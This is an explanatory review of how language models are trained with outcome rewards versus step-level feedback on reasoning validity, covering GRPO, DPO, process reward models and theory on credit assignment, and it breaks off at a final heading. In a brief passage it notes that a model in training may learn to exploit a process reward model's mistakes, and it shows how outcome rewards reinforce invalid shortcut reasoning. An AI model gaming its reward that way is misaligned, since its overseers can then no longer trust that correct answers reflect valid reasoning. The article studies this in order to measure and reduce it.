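# Training language models with feedback on the validity of their reasoning steps

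## Valid reasoning, correct answers and how models are trained

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further on particular tasks. Current models usually write out their reasoning before answering questions that take several steps, such as problems in mathematics or logic. A model can reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning, because a step that does not follow from anything before it may still happen to lead to that answer.

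Much of the further training uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Step feedback is a judgement on the individual reasoning steps. It can come from people, another model, or a prover, which is a program that decides or checks whether a formal conclusion follows from formal premises. Researchers who train models with step feedback want them to reason validly more often, including on problems without such feedback.

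### Validity, truth and correct answers

An argument is deductively valid if it has no counterexample, meaning a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes two ways to determine whether an argument is valid. One can give a proof, made of small steps that each follow an accepted rule, or look for a counterexample.

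An argument can be valid even if its premises are false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. A valid argument whose premises are also true is called "sound", and its conclusion is always true. An invalid argument can also have true premises and a true conclusion. The same article, written when John Paul II was pope, gives the example that every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. This argument is invalid because someone who isn't a pope could also live there.

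*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a question about an employee called Alex. Here is a version of it.

1. Everyone who is an engineer or a manager has access.
2. Alex is an engineer.
3. Alex is not a manager.

Premise 2 implies that Alex is an engineer or a manager, since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. Together with premise 1, this implies that he has access. Premise 3 isn't needed.

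A careless reasoner might instead start from premise 3 and conclude that Alex lacks access because he is not a manager. This is the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which means inferring "not Q" from "if P then Q" and "not P". Under premise 1, managers have access, but other people may have it too. Alex is a counterexample because he has access without being a manager, and a visitor with a guest pass would be another.

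Invalid reasoning can also reach the correct answer, as in "Alex is not a manager, so he must be an engineer. Engineers have access. So Alex has access." A step is valid if its conclusion must be true when the premises it uses are true. The first step here is invalid because someone who is not a manager might be an accountant. Its conclusion is correct, since premise 2 states that Alex is an engineer, but the step does not use premise 2.

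Suppose the staff list is out of date and Alex has moved to accounts. The good route through premises 1 and 2 is still valid, but its conclusion may be false. Checking steps can therefore guarantee that a conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true.

### Writing the steps out

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that they could get existing models to write such chains, without any training, by placing a few worked examples before the question. One test question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 without the worked examples, but with them it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematics word problems, eight examples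 more than doubled the scores of the largest models. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored lower than when they answered directly.

Later "reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1 of 2024, write long chains without needing examples, because their developers trained them to.

Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that had ended in correct answers and found that two had reached them by coincidence. Later studies have measured this problem much more thoroughly. They cautioned that a chain only suggests how the model might have reached its answer, and that fully explaining the computation behind it was an open question. Step feedback has the same limit because it covers only the written steps, not whatever else happened inside the model.

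### Imitation, preference and reward

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of three kinds of training that recur in this field. Developers collect good solutions and train the model to predict each token of them, as in its original training. The model learns to imitate these solutions, so the result depends heavily on who or what wrote them. The training doesn't include bad solutions labeled as bad.

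Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. The older approach first fits a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a score. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap between their scores, so that a gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. A second stage then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the two stages can collapse into one. Their method, DPO, adjusts the language model directly to reduce the following quantity for each pair:

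loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred response and l the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model, normally the starting model, assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method discourages drift from the reference. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. For reasoning, a developer can pair a solution in which every step is valid with one that contains an invalid step. The comparison is still between whole responses, so it does not identify the invalid step.

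In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses during training. Each complete response, called a rollout, receives a reward from an answer key, a reward model or a prover, and the training update makes highly rewarded text more likely. The model therefore learns from its own mistakes and successes, which it cannot do when fine-tuned on solutions written by people.

### How GRPO shares out credit

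A reward means little without a baseline. Full marks on a problem that the model always solves carry no information, while full marks on one that it nearly always fails are worth a lot. The advantage is how much better than a baseline a response or step scored, and it sets the direction and size of the update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used earlier method, estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues dispensed with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the method samples a group of responses and compares them with each other:

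advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Two further techniques keep training stable. One caps how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and the other penalizes moving far from a reference model. With GRPO, the team raised its 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Suppose the model gives four responses to the question about Alex, and each response gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

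| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Alex is an engineer, so he is an engineer or a manager, so he has access. | 1 | +1 |
| Alex is not a manager, so he must be an engineer, so he has access. | 1 | +1 |
| Alex is not a manager, so he lacks access. | 0 | −1 |
| Alex is an engineer, so he is an engineer or a manager. But he is not a manager, so he lacks access. | 0 | −1 |

Under an outcome reward, GRPO assigns each response's advantage to every token in it. The invalid step in the second response is therefore reinforced as much as the valid steps in the first. The fourth response opens with a valid step, which training discourages as much as the fallacy that follows. Over thousands of problems, some of this misassigned credit should average out, since valid steps presumably lead to correct answers more often than invalid ones do. How much averages out depends on how often invalid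 steps still lead to correct answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. With right-or-wrong rewards, a single correct response among 64 would have an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 if half were correct. If that response reached the correct answer by luck, training would very strongly reinforce its faulty steps. When all the responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

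*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step feedback. A process reward model, which is trained to score the individual steps of another model's reasoning, rates each response, and the method normalises the step ratings across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised ratings for its own step and all later ones. The advantage therefore varies along the response, but errors in later steps still lower the advantage of earlier ones.

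### Deductive reliability

Deductive reliability is how consistently a model produces reasoning chains in which every step is valid, whatever the subject matter. This standard is demanding because a single invalid step is enough to fail it. If each step is valid with probability p and errors are independent, a chain of N steps has no errors with probability p^N. At 99% per step, about 82% of 20-step chains and 61% of 50-step chains have no errors.

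By the same calculation, the error rate per step has to be about 0.1% for 95% of 50-step chains to be free of error. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derive a threshold of the same form for systems that check each intermediate result and try again after a rejection. Under their assumptions, extra attempts make the system less likely to get stuck but don't reduce the errors that the check lets through. Reducing those errors requires a better generator or a better check.

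*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the formula to a 2023 argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied it to single tokens to suggest that long outputs must go wrong. The paper objects that tokens are not all alike. The same is true of reasoning steps. If a chain contains 19 routine steps and one hard one, the average error rate describes none of them well.

Errors can also cluster, so step accuracy cannot replace a count of fully valid chains. Suppose 100 chains of 20 steps each contain 20 invalid steps in total. Step accuracy is 99% wherever the errors fall, but the number of fully valid chains is about 82 if the errors fall at random, 99 if they are all in one chain, and 80 if each is in a different chain.

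There is evidence that errors cluster. Sinha and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that models make more errors when their own earlier errors are in context. Hiding older turns reduced the effect, while asking the model to check its own work did not fully remove it. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were no less prone to the effect, but it disappeared when models reasoned in writing before responding. The task was to look up numbers and keep a running total, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to logical deduction.

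The calculation does not strictly require the steps to be independent. Liu and colleagues' proof shows that it is enough for each step to have at least probability p of being right given that all the earlier ones were. The product is then a lower bound on the probability that every step is right. The bound does not account for repair, in which a model notices a mistake, goes back and still finishes with the correct answer, so answer accuracy can be well above the share of chains with no invalid step.

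### Four sources of test problems

Experiments on logical reasoning often reuse the same few datasets. Most of these datasets use first-order logic, the standard formal logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some".

ProofWriter, from 2021, consists of facts and rules in simple English that a program generated from templates such as "Every A is B", along with proofs. Human annotators wrote FOLIO, drawing on Wikipedia. Its language and rules are more varied, but it is small and includes no reasoning chains.

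Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, built ProverQA to combine the advantages of both. A prover called Prover9 works out the logical structure of each problem, and a language model turns it into a short story with irrelevant facts mixed in. The 1,500 problems are divided equally into easy (1–2 steps), medium (3–5) and hard (6–9), and the possible answers are true, false and uncertain. The best models they tested barely passed 50% on the hard problems, but Zhang and colleagues have since reported about 93% for a trained 8-billion-parameter model. Scores from different papers are not always comparable. For example, Chen, Zhou and Zhang, in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), removed the "uncertain" problems, which raises the score for blind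 guessing from one in three to one in two.

Knights-and-knaves puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. If A says "B and I are both knaves", A cannot be a knight, because the statement would be false. So A is a knave and the statement is a lie, which means B must be a knight. A program can generate any number of these puzzles and make them harder by adding islanders.

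## Why rewarding correct answers can leave invalid steps

An outcome reward can improve a model's answers far more than its reasoning. Chen, Zhou and Zhang measured both in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 ProverQA problems, with eight responses to each problem. A response in the required format received a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0.1 if it was wrong. Any other response received 0.

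They then tested the model on hard problems kept out of training, sampling 16 responses to each. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning in each response was valid.

| Share of responses to hard problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 46.0% | 91.3% |
| Correct answer and valid reasoning | 9.0% | 22.0% |
| Correct answer but invalid reasoning | 37.0% | 69.3% |

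The outcome reward made valid reasoning more than twice as common, but the share of correct answers that came with valid reasoning rose only from about 20% to 24%. On 128 still harder problems, the trained model answered 87.0% correctly, but only 11.9% of its responses were both correct and valid. A reward that also depended on a prover's check of each step raised the 22.0% to 76.1%.

The model could easily get answers right by luck. The team had removed the problems whose answer was "uncertain", so a guess between true and false was right half the time, although the prompt still offered all three options. The untrained model scored 46.0%, so it could have gained a few points just by never answering "uncertain".

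Many of the invalid steps sound reasonable. In one response, the model inferred "not self-centered" from "community-oriented", and then "selfless" from "not self-centered", although the premises set other conditions for being selfless. In another, it concluded that a man who faced adversity and stayed motivated had overcome his challenge, although this did not follow from the premises.

These figures depend on the judge's accuracy. Chen, Zhou and Zhang read ten of the trained model's responses themselves and agreed with the judge on all ten. Eight contained an invalid deduction, one misread a premise and one was entirely correct. Ten is a small sample, but the judge would have to be wrong very often to account for a gap of 69 points.

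A guess is much less likely to be correct in knights-and-knaves puzzles, because there are 256 ways to sort eight islanders into knights and knaves. Chen, Zhou and Zhang also trained a model on these puzzles with an outcome reward. With three islanders, 99.8% of its answers were correct and 68.6% of its responses were both correct and valid. With eight, the figures were 94.3% and 47.9%. Valid reasoning was more common than on ProverQA, as one would expect if invalid steps persist where they often lead to the correct answer, but the two kinds of problem also differ in their language and rules. About half of the correct answers to the eight-islander puzzles came with invalid reasoning, which lucky guesses can't explain. The model may have skipped steps, repaired errors along the way, or found the answer by means it did not write down.

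The gap between correct answers and valid reasoning can be much smaller. *ContextRL* (2026) studies a model that handles images and text. One pass through its training data produced about 230,000 responses, of which 20,600 (8.9%) had mistakes in the reasoning but an answer that matched the answer key. These were roughly 15% of the responses with a matching answer.

### The task-advantage ratio

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) works out when an outcome reward favors the correct step. It studies a simplified model that picks one operation from a fixed set at each step. Training uses only the responses whose final output passes a check, and it changes only how often the model picks each operation.

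Their central quantity is the task-advantage ratio, which compares the model's chance of success with and without a given step:

ratio = P(success, if the model takes the step) / P(success, if it does not)

Each operation has a score, from which the model computes the probability of picking it. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the expected change in this score is proportional to

P(step, given success) × (1 − P(step)) × (1 − 1/ratio)

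The first two factors are never negative, so a step becomes more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. The step's validity affects this only by changing the chance of success.

A valid step can have a ratio below 1 if the model is bad at following it up. In an example adapted from the paper, a problem has two steps, and at each one the model takes either the valid step or a shortcut. Two valid steps always lead to the correct answer, two shortcuts do so half the time, and one of each never does.

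Suppose the model chooses a valid step over a shortcut 20% of the time at each of two stages. If its first step is valid, it succeeds only if the second is also valid, which happens 20% of the time. If it starts with a shortcut, it takes another 80% of the time, and two shortcuts succeed half the time, so its chance of success is 40%. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.5. Valid first steps occur in 20% of all responses but only 11% of successful ones, so training on the successful responses makes valid first steps rarer. It also makes a valid second step less likely, which lowers the ratio further.

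The model ends up taking only shortcuts. Its accuracy rises from 36% to 50%, but the share of fully valid reasoning chains falls from 4% to zero.

| Chance of taking the valid step | Success after a valid first step | Success after a shortcut | Ratio | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | Only shortcuts remain |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1 | No push either way |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2 | Only valid steps remain |

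The result depends entirely on whether the starting model takes the valid step more than a third of the time. If p is the chance of taking the valid step, the average reward is p² + (1 − p)²/2, which falls as p rises from 0 to 1/3. Any method that makes small changes to increase the average reward will therefore push a model that starts below 1/3 towards shortcuts, whether or not the method trains only on successes.

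Barzilai and colleagues also prove when training will find the correct chain. At every step, the correct operation must have a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed margin α > 0, and every other operation must have a ratio below 1. This must hold for the starting model and for every version of it that is at least as likely to pick each correct operation. Training then reaches any desired success rate below 100% with high probability. The number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, and is larger when the margin is small or the starting model rarely picks the correct operations.

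The margin depends on how much each error reduces the chance of success. If each error halves it, the correct operation has a ratio of at least 2. If each error reduces it by only a tenth, the guaranteed ratio is about 1.1. A model that usually recovers from its errors therefore gains less from avoiding them.

True-or-false problems can be worse. Suppose a chain with any invalid step gives the correct answer exactly half the time. A valid step then helps only if all the other steps are valid too. If the model takes each valid step half the time, the margin for a problem with n steps is 1/2^(n−1), or about 0.002 for ten steps. At 90% per step, it would be about 0.39, so the difficulty is greatest for weak models. Barzilai and colleagues prove the 1/2^(n−1) result for parity problems, in which the model must multiply a hidden selection of +1s and −1s. They think such extreme cases are unlikely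 in practice because incorrect steps typically make a correct answer less likely.

### Evidence that outcome rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make a more optimistic argument about whole chains. They call a chain correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Suppose that a correct chain leads to the correct answer with probability a, and an incorrect chain with a lower probability b. If c is the share of correct chains and s the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are as follows:

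- correct chains: (1 − c)(a − b)/s
- incorrect chains: −c(a − b)/s

Training reinforces an incorrect chain of reasoning when it happens to reach the correct answer. On average, though, incorrect chains have a negative advantage and correct ones have a positive advantage. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes correct chains steadily more common.

Training doesn't always make valid chains more common when a is greater than b, because different chains share steps. In the two-step example with a 20% chance of taking the valid step, fully valid chains always succeed and other chains succeed a third of the time, so a is greater than b. Training still makes valid chains rarer, because valid steps also occur in mixed chains, which always fail, and these failures outweigh the successes of the few fully valid chains. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition, that a is greater than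 b, can itself fail, for example when a model has a mistaken habit that happens to produce correct answers.

The experiments by Wen and colleagues are better evidence. Earlier researchers had found that a model solves as many problems before training with an outcome reward as after it, if it gets enough attempts at each problem. This suggested that the training only made the model faster at finding solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on mathematics problems with an outcome reward, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

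On the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model stayed ahead regardless of the number of attempts allowed. Its lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on a third that includes many physics problems. Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model check each reasoning chain several times, and the trained model still scored well when every check had to approve the chain.

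They also repeated the training themselves to see how the reasoning changed. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the start. But after 180 training steps, accuracy on the easier training questions was close to 100% while a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

In both this result and the ProverQA result, the outcome reward made valid reasoning more common but left many invalid chains. The results may look different partly because of the answer format. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an invalid chain is much less likely to reach the correct answer by luck than it would be on a true-or-false question. The models also differed in size, and the judges may have differed in strictness.

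An outcome reward can teach a model to find errors in individual steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge solutions written by other models. The judge reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Only this prediction affects its reward.

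Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first incorrect step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The much larger GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training. A judge trained on step labels from people scored 56.5, but it was built on a different model, so its lower score is only weak evidence about the labels.

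Fan and colleagues explain that the reward encourages the judge to check steps only if the judge cannot tell at first look whether the answer is correct, and if the validity of the steps largely determines whether it is. Mathematics problems usually meet the second condition, but true-or-false logic problems may not, because invalid steps can easily lead to the correct answer. On tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns, the gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

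### How many examples each kind of feedback needs

Step feedback carries more information than a single reward at the end, but Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, it makes only a modest difference to the number of examples a model needs. They consider a learner with a fixed collection of recorded attempts at a task. Each step has a reward, but with outcome supervision the learner sees only the total for each attempt.

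The learner can estimate the missing step rewards by looking for values that add up to the observed totals. It can then use any method designed for step rewards. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the extra error is at most of the order of

H^1.5 × √(C/N)

where H is the number of steps and N the number of recorded attempts. C measures how well the recordings cover the choices that the trained model will make, and a smaller value means better coverage. Outcome supervision is therefore no harder "up to polynomial factors", meaning that the extra cost grows at most as a fixed power of the number of steps and not exponentially.

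The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situations. If many attempts reach the same point by different routes, their totals help separate the value of what came before that point from the value of what comes after. In a language model, the situation at each step normally includes all the text so far, so two responses that have diverged never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues note, in their discussion of DPO, that the recordings then essentially have to cover whole responses. This can make C exponentially larger, in which case the proof offers much less reassurance.

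The result also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. If each valid step earned one point, that sum would be the number of valid steps. It would not measure whether the final answer is correct, since invalid steps can also lead to a correct answer. The theorem concerns how well the learner maximizes the total reward, so when the reward is for correct answers, a model that always reaches them by shortcuts earns the maximum.

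Jia and colleagues also analyze step rewards based on how much each step changes the expected final reward. They prove that maximizing these step rewards leads to the same best behavior as maximizing the outcome reward. Because these step rewards favor useful steps, an invalid step that helps the model reach the correct answer would score well.

The gap can be much larger for a learner that collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that learns efficiently from outcomes when a similar coverage condition holds. But it also constructs a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes alone grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With step rewards, known methods need a number that grows roughly with d². The problem is artificial, but it shows that outcomes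 aren't always nearly as informative as step rewards.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares learning from final answers with learning from complete worked solutions. If the learner sees every token of a correct chain, the number of examples it needs has an upper limit that does not depend on the chain's length. If it sees only the final answers, that number may stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on what it has to learn. These results concern imitation, in which someone supplies the correct chains, whereas step feedback judges chains that the model wrote itself. The paper also tests the learner only on final answers.

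In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) makes the most specific claim about how much step labels reduce the number of examples needed. Guo states that the reduction is a factor of about n/ln n for chains of n steps, which is 6.7 for 20 steps. The claimed reduction requires that different reasoners can produce the same pattern of final answers through different steps. In an experiment on MATH problems, Guo measured a factor of 4.8.

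The theorem stated in the thesis does not support the larger claim, a saving of n/ln n. It shows that for T examples, the error is at most proportional to n ln(T/n)/T with step labels and at least proportional to n ln(T)/T without them. These bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor, so they cannot establish that saving. The measured factor of 4.8 does not depend on the proof, but it comes from training a judge, not a model that writes its own chains.

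The theorems reach different conclusions about efficiency because they differ in what the learner sees, whether its data cover the right situations, and what it is learning to do. None of them compares how many invalid steps remain in a trained model's reasoning chains.

### Direct comparisons

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared outcome and step rewards by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on the word problems in GSM8K. Their step reward was the proportion of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for very long chains. They also tried mixtures of the two rewards, and checked whether some of the models' reasoning was valid on a sample of 45 questions.

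| Reward | Correct answers (1,319 questions) | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |

The step reward raised accuracy by ten points more than the outcome reward did. But only 22% of the chains from the model trained with the step reward alone were valid (10 questions), compared with 40% for the outcome reward (18 questions), even though the abstract says that the step reward led to more valid steps. These counts are too small to be confident of the difference, but they show no sign that the step reward alone made reasoning more valid.

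The reward probably left invalid steps in place because it measured whether steps matched the reference solution, not whether they were valid. A step can match a calculation in that solution without following from the steps before it, and a chain with many matching steps can still contain contradictions. The model trained on steps alone wrote the longest chains relative to the reference solutions, and when Palandye and colleagues had GPT-4o classify its errors, they found frequent contradictions. Adding a small outcome reward was accompanied by much more valid reasoning and a drop in accuracy of less than three points.

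A small step reward can likewise help a model trained mainly on outcomes. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) covers several kinds of logical reasoning, including abduction (inferring an explanation from observations). Part of the reward depended on how well the model's steps matched a reference chain. When that part had no weight, training made the model worse at abduction than it had been at the start. When it had a weight of 20%, the model's performance recovered. Abductive conclusions are not deductively valid, so this result supports step rewards in general more than it supports rewards for validity.

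Combining outcome and step rewards is also difficult when a response has good steps but a wrong answer. The outcome reward discourages everything in such a response, including the good steps. Rewarding those steps corrects this if the step scores are reliable, but otherwise the model may learn to write fluent but incorrect reasoning. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the step scores of wrong responses so that they average zero. Wrong responses with better steps still score higher than other wrong responses, but the step scores give wrong responses no net reward as a group.

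*VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcome rewards and process reward models. An outcome reward is hard to exploit if the answer check is trustworthy, but it does not show which steps were useful. A process reward model gives more detailed feedback, but it can be biased, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

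## Step feedback from people and from trained judges

People can judge whether a reasoning step is correct, but they can't read every response a model writes during reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore collect human labels for a limited number of steps and train a process reward model to predict them. The reward model can then score new solutions, to choose the best of several or to provide rewards for further training.

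### The first comparison with human labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a model-written solution, in which they marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The team counted every step before the first major mistake as correct and the rest as incorrect. After removing about 20% of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed or a problem was ambiguous, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

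These labels don't quite measure validity. A later step counts as incorrect even if it follows from the earlier ones, and an annotator might accept an invalid step that happens to state something true.

A process reward model is usually a language model with a different training target. It takes the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, and outputs the probability p that the step is correct. Training minimizes a loss, which is −log p if the step's label is "correct" and −log(1 − p) if it is "incorrect". When p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 in the first case and 2.30 in the second, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, only the token that ends each step has a target.

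Uesato and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model. It too gives a score after each step, but they labeled every step in its training data by whether the solution's final answer was correct.

The researchers used both reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each problem and to train the answering model. In the step-based training, the answering model proposed 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one the process reward model scored highest. The researchers then fine-tuned the answering model on the finished solutions.

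| Training of the answering model | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
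| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Own solutions with high outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then steps with high process-model scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The last column gives the share of correct answers whose reasoning contained at least one incorrect step. Training on correct answers alone produced almost as few wrong answers as imitating human-written solutions, but it produced faulty reasoning more often. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer.

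The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, because each comes from 200 solutions and the annotators often disagreed. The 3.8% in the last row would be 0.5% if both annotators had to find an error and 7.1% if one was enough. Each solution was also chosen from 96 candidates. Using the step scores in training did not measurably improve reasoning beyond using them to choose a solution (3.8% against 3.5%). When the model wrote just one solution, training with the step scores reduced wrong answers from 41.1% to 34.4%, but training on correct answers alone reduced them to 35.0%. Uesato and colleagues did not report how often the reasoning in these single solutions was faulty.

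The outcome reward model was good at judging steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognize correct steps than to work out the answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where incorrect steps seldom lead to the correct answer, whereas in true-or-false logic problems incorrect steps often do.

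### A larger set of labels and a better selector

OpenAI collected far more labels for a harder set of problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. A model derived from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of the answers in a screening test. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favor one way of solving the problem.

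The labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and every other step was negative. A valid step therefore counted as negative if it contained a calculation that was hard to check. *VersaPRM* (2025), which describes a process reward model for several subjects, similarly labels a step "bad" if verifying it takes extensive effort. Such labels favor reasoning that is easy to follow, which may be desirable but is not the same as validity.

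A process reward model learns little from labels on obvious errors, so Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current model. In a smaller experiment, where a large process reward model replaced the human labellers, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. In PRM800K, 14% of the solutions reach the correct answer, but 73% of the labelled steps are correct. An outcome reward would have discouraged most of those correct steps along with the errors.

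To compare solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues used the product. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. A developer could instead use the minimum, which is the score of the worst step, or the mean. The made-up scores below show how much the choice can matter.

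| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Four steps at 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean is a poor measure of validity because it ranks the solution with an obvious error above the one with four slightly doubtful steps, even though one invalid step is enough to make a chain invalid. The product ranks the long solution below the one with four slightly doubtful steps. That ranking is right if the scores are accurate, but if the process reward model just scores every step slightly too low, the product penalizes solutions for their length.

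The choice between product and minimum made little difference for Lightman and colleagues. With 1,860 solutions to choose from for each problem, the product led to a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems and the minimum on 77.6%, a gap of three problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

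The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison is less direct. In the smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues gave both kinds of feedback on the same solutions, and step feedback was still better.

Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model only to choose among answers. They deliberately did not train the answering model with it, though they described such training as a natural next step. OpenAI's web announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point because it describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds as though the answering model received the rewards.

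The 78.2% also counts solutions with correct answers, whether or not their reasoning is valid. Lightman and colleagues give examples of errors that their process reward model missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The process reward model accepted a step that counted five favorable outcomes out of 30, one for each color. There are actually ten, because Bob has two balls of the color he received from Alice and can return either one.

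### Reinforcement Learning from Logical Feedback

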